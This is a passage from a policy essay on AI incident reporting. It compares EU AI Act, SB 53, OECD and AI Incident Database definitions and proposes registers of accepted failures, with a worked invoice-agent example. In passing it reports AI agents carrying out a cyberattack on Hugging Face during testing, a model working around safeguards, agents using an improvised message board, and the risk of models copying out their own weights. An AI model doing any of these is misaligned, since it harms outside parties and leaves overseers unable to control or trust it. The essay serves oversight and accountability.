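This definition is also based on harm, but its bar is much lower than California's. One serious injury is enough, and the developer need not have lost control of anything. The definition also covers harm caused "indirectly". Under draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025, an AI system that misreads a medical scan can cause a serious incident even if a doctor made the final decision. The draft lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of malfunctions, but these are reportable only when they lead to one of the four results.

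Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident to the national authority once it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Providers may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. To avoid double reporting, the article leaves most incidents involving AI in medical devices to the rules for those devices.

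The duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or rank emergency calls, and in practice it has not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until those dates, providers have little reason to prepare reports under Article 73, though they may still have to report some of the same events under other laws.

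General-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude come under a separate article, which the amendment did not postpone. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most capable ones to track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models gives the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the deadlines as a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, an update every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

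The code differs from SB 53 in several ways that help keep failures on record. Companies that sign it must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and must give users and other developers a clear way to report them. Their own reports must include the chain of events, the model's role in it and an analysis of the root cause, whereas SB 53 requires only a short description. The code also has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies must report within five days. These include cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

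In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank CEP, concludes that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the AI Act altogether, even though it seems to fit that category closely. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on the market. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before a release.

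His argument is strongest for the research model behind most of the agents. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, also took part. If it was already on the EU market in July, the AI Office could argue that a cyberattack by a marketed model is reportable wherever it began. OpenAI could answer that it had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, so the agents were not running the product it sells. Küsters wants the Commission to use the code or new guidance to settle how companies should report incidents during testing. He cites aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations.

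### Hazards and near harm

Public databases use looser definitions than legislators do, partly because an entry creates no paperwork for the company. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A faulty update that a hospital catches before anyone relies on it would be a hazard.

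The OECD runs a monitor that collects events from the news and explains why each one qualifies. The explanation in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026) relies on an allegation that the use of ChatGPT had directly led to breaches of privacy law. The label therefore depends on a public claim that may turn out to be wrong. A reader who disagrees can at least see the reasoning, as an engineer can when a manufacturer lists its "no effect" failures separately.

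The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that has collected reports since 2020, defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Its editors classify a danger that has not yet produced such an event as an "issue". When a later event involves the same system and cause as a known incident and similar harm, they record it as a variant of that incident instead of counting a new one.

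A rising total means different things under these two schemes. If the OECD's hazards doubled while its incidents stayed level, a reader could see that more was going wrong but that safeguards or luck were still preventing harm. In the AI Incident Database, the same change would appear as a rise in incidents, and a reader would have to open the entries to find out how many had hurt someone. But with a single category, editors don't have to decide whether a borderline case, such as a frightening but harmless malfunction, is a hazard or an incident.

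Both databases rely on public information. The OECD's monitor could not have included the port sweep of 27 June until OpenAI described it two months later. Neither records how much people use the systems in its entries, so their totals, like the device reports in MAUDE, can't be used to calculate failure rates.

### Should a report wait for harm?

The best reason for a harm-based trigger is clarity. A company knows whether someone has died, and a court can check, but the company may not know whether an agent was "deceptive". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and that four years later there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. It argues that enforceability depends on such definitions. The Future Society's *Serious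 AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on an international meeting of policy specialists, likewise finds existing definitions of AI incidents inconsistent and unclear.

A harm-based trigger also keeps the number of reports manageable. Anthropic found its model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the rate were 0.01% and a company monitored ten million completions a month, reporting every case would mean 1,000 reports a month from that company alone. Cal OES also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and its staff would soon find the reports mind-numbing, as FDA reviewers did when they had to read near-identical reports.

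Laseter, whom UVA Darden quotes, worries instead that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering information. He thinks policy should aim above all for fast disclosure and cooperation in fixing problems. The state sued OpenAI after it published a long account of its mistakes, which gives his worry some support. But the episode also supports a mandatory rule because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that disclose under a voluntary system face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the other developers' silence did not mean they had none.

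Arnold and Llerena object to harm-based triggers mainly because these triggers produce little new information. If a model contributes to 50 deaths, the government will hear about it without a reporting law. They also find the deception clause circular, because a company must determine whether an event shows deception or increased risk before it has to report the event, but this often becomes clear only after an investigation.

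Requiring reports only when a loss of control injures someone also makes it hard to tell whether losses of control are becoming more common. Suppose that one in 200 injures someone. A company with 80 losses of control in a year would have a 67% chance (0.995⁸⁰) of having nothing to report. If the number doubled to 160 the next year, that chance would still be 45%. A regulator that received no reports in either year could not detect the doubling, while one that counted every loss of control would see the increase immediately. The NRC counts precursors to core damage for the same reason.

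A law can define reportable failures precisely without waiting for someone to be hurt. "An agent reached the internet from a test environment that was meant to be isolated" is as easy to check as a death, and much easier than "materially increased catastrophic risk". But a list of specific triggers misses failures that nobody thought of in advance. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency update the list, and would include unexpected events and security failures as well as signs of dangerous new abilities.

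They also propose a way to handle the volume of reports. If each report requires little information, the law can cover many kinds of event and reserve detailed investigations for a few. Most reports could be periodic, with cases grouped and companies anonymous, and a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. They suggest that some events might matter less once they are thoroughly understood, but the stapler reports are a reason for caution. The FDA understood stapler malfunctions well enough to exempt them, and yearly reports then more than quadrupled out of public view. A regulator could safely drop the written accounts of a familiar failure if it kept a count of occurrences.

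### Four events under five definitions

The differences are easiest to see in particular cases, such as the Hugging Face attack or an internal alert with no harm outside the company, like the port sweep that OpenAI's security tool flagged on 27 June.

Suppose an emergency service uses an AI system to rank calls by urgency. The provider states publicly that the system ranks 1% of urgent calls too low. It ranks the call of a man having a heart attack too low, and he waits 20 minutes longer for an ambulance and suffers lasting damage. The system is still within its published error rate, but the EU's definition has no exception for expected errors, so the provider would have to report the injury once Article 73 takes practical effect. The SB 53 definition probably excludes the injury even if the system runs on a frontier model, because a wrong ranking is not a loss of control in any ordinary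 sense.

The last case is a month of degraded answers with no identified injury, like the one Claude's users had in August 2025. No binding definition covers it. It could count as an OECD hazard if people were relying on the answers for something dangerous, such as medicine doses. The AI Incident Database would probably require a specific event in which someone came close to harm, and a slight decline spread over millions of conversations may never produce one.

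| Definition | Hugging Face attack | Internal alert, no outside harm | Injury within the published error rate | Month of degraded answers, no known injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, also used in New York and Illinois | Not reportable, according to California | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
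| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Probably not for the research model, arguable for GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably not reportable | Reportable if a signatory's model was involved | Not reportable |
| OECD | Incident | Hazard | Incident | Hazard if harm was plausible |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident if editors see near harm, otherwise an issue | Incident | Probably not an incident |

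## Ways to keep accepted failures on record, and their costs

No binding law requires a company to report that its AI system gave slightly worse answers for a month, but the company can still record such failures. One way is to keep a register of accepted failures, which lists each fault the company has decided to tolerate, with the reasons and figures behind the decision. Keeping a register takes staff time, and opposing lawyers could obtain it in a lawsuit. Critics of incident reporting also doubt that counting more incidents makes anyone safer.

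### Record first, judge later

People who decide whether a failure matters before they record it tend to leave out the ones they know how to handle. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 practitioners at a hospital in Ontario about safety problems they could solve on the spot. Most of them usually fixed the problem without reporting it. They thought near misses were not worth reporting because the patient had not been harmed, and they saw other problems as one-time events. But if everyone fixes a problem without reporting it, nobody can find out how often it happens.

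An AI company can use software to log the outcome of every task, along with the model version, and have staff classify the failures later. The log will still miss failures that the software cannot recognise. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a register also needs a way to take in complaints.

Logging also reduces users' privacy. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to collect as little personal data as possible, but acknowledge that this may leave too little detail to trace a failure's cause. This conflict is milder for a known fault, because a date, a version number and a severity are often enough to count it.

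### Who accepted it, why and until when

Each entry in the register should state who is responsible for the fault, why it is tolerated, what assumptions that decision rests on and when the acceptance expires. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires some of this. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, staff must document every risk acceptance in a hazard tracking system, and a representative of the military system's users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

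Written assumptions are useful because other people can check them. If Thiokol had stated that its limit on seal erosion assumed the first ring would seal, the acceptance would have lapsed as soon as inspectors examined the nozzle joint from the April 1985 flight and found that the first ring had not sealed.

An expiry date on an accepted failure works only if the acceptance ends by default and renewing it requires new figures. Otherwise renewal can become a habit, as it did when Lawrence Mulloy waived the Space Shuttle's launch constraint for one flight after another.

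### A worked register

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that files invoices for its clients. The agent handles 1 million tasks a month and puts an invoice in the wrong client's account in 0.1% of them, or 1,000 times a month. The head of operations accepts the fault for a year because a clerk can correct each error in six minutes, which adds up to 100 hours a month. About 1% of the errors are serious, meaning that a client sees someone else's invoice before the clerk moves it.

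A year later a better model has halved the failure rate to 0.05%, but the agent now handles 20 million tasks a month:

20,000,000 × 0.0005 = 10,000 failures a month

| Register entry | At acceptance | A year later | Limit that triggers review | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 0.05% | Above 0.1% | No |
| Share of failures that are serious | 1% | 1% | Above 2% | No |
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 20 million | Above 2 million | Yes |
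| Failures a month | 1,000 | 10,000 | Above 2,000 | Yes |
| Serious failures a month | 10 | 100 | Above 20 | Yes |
| Assumption that one clerk can correct the errors | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | Above 160 hours | Yes |
| Expiry date | 12 months away | Reached | On the date | Yes |

Correcting the agent's errors now takes more than six full-time clerks. If the company still employs only one, most of the errors will go uncorrected, and the share that clients see will soon rise too. Yet the agent is within specification, and a manager who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the year had gone well.

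The limits also trigger a review sooner. If tasks and failures each grew by a steady percentage, tasks would pass 2 million in the third month and failures would pass 2,000 in the fourth. With only an expiry date, no review would be required until the twelfth month. For systems already in use, MIL-STD-882E similarly requires someone to accept the revised risk if new data show that a known hazard is more or less risky than previously thought.

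After a review, the company could reasonably renew the acceptance and hire more clerks, since each invoice is half as likely to go astray as it was a year ago and the agent does 20 times as much work. To keep failures at 1,000 a month, it would have needed a failure rate of 0.005%, a tenth of what it achieved, so the total works better as a trigger for review than as a ceiling. The rate matters most to a client deciding whether to use the agent, while the total matters to whoever has to deal with the errors.

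However, reviews take time. At this pace the number of tasks doubles about every three months, so a company with 50 such entries could face 200 reviews a year. It could set wider limits for minor faults, provided it keeps the original figures beside the new ones.

### Letting an outsider change the label

The register still depends on what the company calls serious. In hospitals, staff and outsiders can differ widely on this. The US health department's inspector general looked for harm among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the inspector general obtained surveys from 154 hospitals about 266 harm events, and that the hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of them.

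Accidental omissions only partly explain why hospitals failed to record many patient harm events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that in many cases staff did not consider the event to be harm, or said that they did not normally record such events. Hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm.

A company can guard against this by letting someone outside the product team reclassify a failure, while keeping the team's original label visible. In the invoice example, a privacy officer might regard every invoice in the wrong account as a breach of confidentiality, whether or not a client opened it. The company would then record 10,000 serious failures a month instead of 100.

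An outsider who doesn't know the work may also misjudge a failure. Charles Billings, who ran NASA's aviation reporting system, warned that an incident's meaning is apparent only in the story behind it. Vincent (2007), in *Incident reporting and patient safety*, takes this to mean that someone who knows the work and its context must interpret the story. A privacy officer would therefore need to talk to the clerks as well as read the register.

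### What the proposals for AI would catch

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% have fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Researchers are still working out what such arrangements should contain.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries and identified seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make:

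- whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold companies accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
- how far a danger must have developed, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

The choice of how far a danger must have developed before it can be reported determines whether a tolerated failure is recorded at all. Wei and Heim distinguish issues, which are flaws in a system, from incidents, which are events that caused harm or could have. A reporting system that accepted issues would record the filing fault on the day engineers found it. But none of the seven choices concerns repeated failures or the amount of use, so a designer could make all seven and still not learn that failures had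 risen tenfold.

Editors of the AI Incident Database have faced this problem. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out that when millions of people use a chatbot, thousands can receive invented answers even if the chance of one is small. They think any scheme meant to record every instance of harm needs a way to handle repeats.

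The monitoring guidelines of Sidhu and colleagues come closest to the register. Under them, monitoring should be continuous, traceable and calibrated to avoid too many false alarms, and it should cover an incident's impact and protect privacy. A company that detects an incident should record the harm's frequency, duration, severity and extent. Staff should log every change to an alert threshold. They may merge or suppress repeated alerts to reduce noise, but the rules for doing so must be open to audit and must never hide severe alerts or new types of anomaly. A company that followed these guidelines would have evidence of the tenfold rise, as long as it recorded 10,000 merged alerts as 10,000 alerts.

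Their template for reports to an outside body would record less. It has an optional field for known limitations, but none for who accepted them, up to what limit or until when. The number of users affected is also optional, and there is no field for the total amount of use. The template defines an incident as over when the system returns to normal functioning, which is awkward for a tolerated failure because the agent normally misfiles some invoices.

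In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) address a later step, deciding which incidents need international attention. They wrote eight criteria and used them to sort ten real cases into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". One criterion groups incidents that share a root cause within a set period, so that many small harms can count as one large one. This mattered for the sexualised images that people made of others with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, below the 4 required to escalate on that ground.

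Gomez and colleagues escalated the images as a group, though they admit that the group did not reach 4 in any category of harm on their numerical scale. The decision therefore seems to have depended on judgement. The misfiled invoices would probably score well below 4 even as a group, and they would be discarded under the criteria. That may be right for a scheme meant to alert other countries, but it means the company needs its own record.

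The paper's other proposal, for standing conditions, suits tolerated failures better. Standing conditions are harms that continue at a low level across many people without a clear beginning or end. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues would trigger an alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of such harm changes abnormally, because an alarm triggered by its mere presence would never stop. Banks similarly escalate fraud losses that exceed a set tolerance.

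In the invoice example, however, the rate fell and the share of serious failures stayed the same, so the proposal would catch the rise in the number of failures only if someone also set a tolerance for that number. Gomez and colleagues allow thresholds for specific categories of harm, so a limit of 2,000 misfiled invoices would fit their scheme. They warn that reliable baselines will need sustained data collection, probably across several developers.

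| Proposal | Would it record the misfiled invoices? | Would it reveal the tenfold rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim's seven choices | Yes, if the system accepts issues or near misses | Only if the designer adds counts |
| Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines | Yes | Yes, inside the company, if merged alerts keep their counts |
| Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template | Yes, if someone files a report | Only if reports keep coming and include the optional numbers |
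| Gomez and colleagues' eight criteria | Probably discarded | Probably not |
| Gomez and colleagues' tolerances | Yes, if they cover this kind of harm | Only with a limit on the number of failures |

Safety performance indicators, which developers of automated cars use, could also reveal the rise if they included a limit on the total.

### The case against counting more

Incident reports can take a lot of work. An article on the medical site KevinMD (2009) said they cost one American hospital $1.6 million a year. It estimated that 30 million reports nationwide took 40 million hours, or $2.4 billion, and described most of that work as unproductive. At that rate of 80 minutes a report, reporting the 10,000 misfiled invoices would take more than 13,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 83 people.

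Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argues that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's system. Airlines added incident reporting to a long tradition of investigating accidents, whereas hospitals focused on collecting reports in databases. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the British health service's national system, and another report of an ordinary fall seldom contains anything new. Macrae would record common falls by other means and keep incident reports for serious or surprising events. He also thinks that many reports of the same problem show that staff are good at reporting but the organisation is bad at learning.

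*Opportunities for incident reporting* is a published reply by researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from primary care. It agrees that hospitals and clinics should not simply aim for more reports, but argues that targeted reporting has value.

Counts of voluntary reports can also mislead. Vincent thinks hospitals' monthly totals measure little except how willing staff are to report, and Billings called counting incidents largely a waste of time. Macrae adds that a fall in reports may mean only that people have grown used to the problem.

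This objection, like Dekker's, largely does not apply to automatic counts. Vincent himself wants hospitals to measure known problems systematically, for instance by monitoring electronic records for signs of harm. A company can likewise count every occurrence of a known software fault automatically, investigate a few in depth, and alert staff only when the count passes a limit in the register. The 10,000 misfiled invoices would then lead to one review.

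### Checking a sample

Where software cannot recognise a failure, people can examine a random sample of cases. The inspector general's hospital study did this and found that the hospitals' own reports missed half of all harm, which no one could have learned from those reports alone. TechTarget notes that the equivalent figure in a 2012 report was 86%, which suggests that hospitals have become better at recording harm.

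Hospitals have not necessarily become better at preventing harm. HHS OIG found that they investigated few of the events they did record and made improvements after even fewer. This supports Macrae's complaint that health care collects too much and does too little.

Sampling also works poorly for rare failures. If the error rate were 0.05% and the invoice company checked 20,000 tasks at random, it would expect to find ten errors. But ten errors would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.09%, so the check could barely confirm that the rate had fallen. It would also take 333 hours at a minute a task. When failures are rare, a sample is more useful for finding those that the automatic count misses than for measuring small changes in the rate.

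### Legal risk and confidential reports

A register is written evidence that a company knew about a fault and chose to tolerate it. Wei and Heim report that people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer documents. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from disclosure in court, although they might not act as they said.

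Aviation has dealt with this fear by separating reports from punishment. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the reporter's identity, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to take action against anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim conclude that it has helped people learn about hazards and has produced information unavailable elsewhere. Their conclusion is better evidence of the system's value than the number of reports.

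Aviation also checks its reports against other records. In an earlier, longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of these reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. This reporting rate is far higher than the hospitals' rate, though a wildlife collision is easier to recognise than many kinds of harm to a patient.

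Other industries may not be able to copy the arrangement. America's railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their staff have almost no unions like those that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes.

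Even so, a confidential channel could catch some failures that a register would miss. The OpenAI team that saw agents using an improvised message board in May 2026 could have described it to an outside body without first deciding what sort of incident it was. Such a channel would help little with the invoice errors, because nobody would report the same error 10,000 times a month.

Familiar failures may therefore need a mandatory count, separate from the confidential accounts. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Making reporting mandatory does not guarantee compliance. In a companion memorandum, HHS OIG found that hospitals had to report only 15 of 94 recorded harm events to an outside authority, and reported five of those.

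The evidence from data breaches is more encouraging. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to a state's attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, which thieves normally cannot use, so companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.
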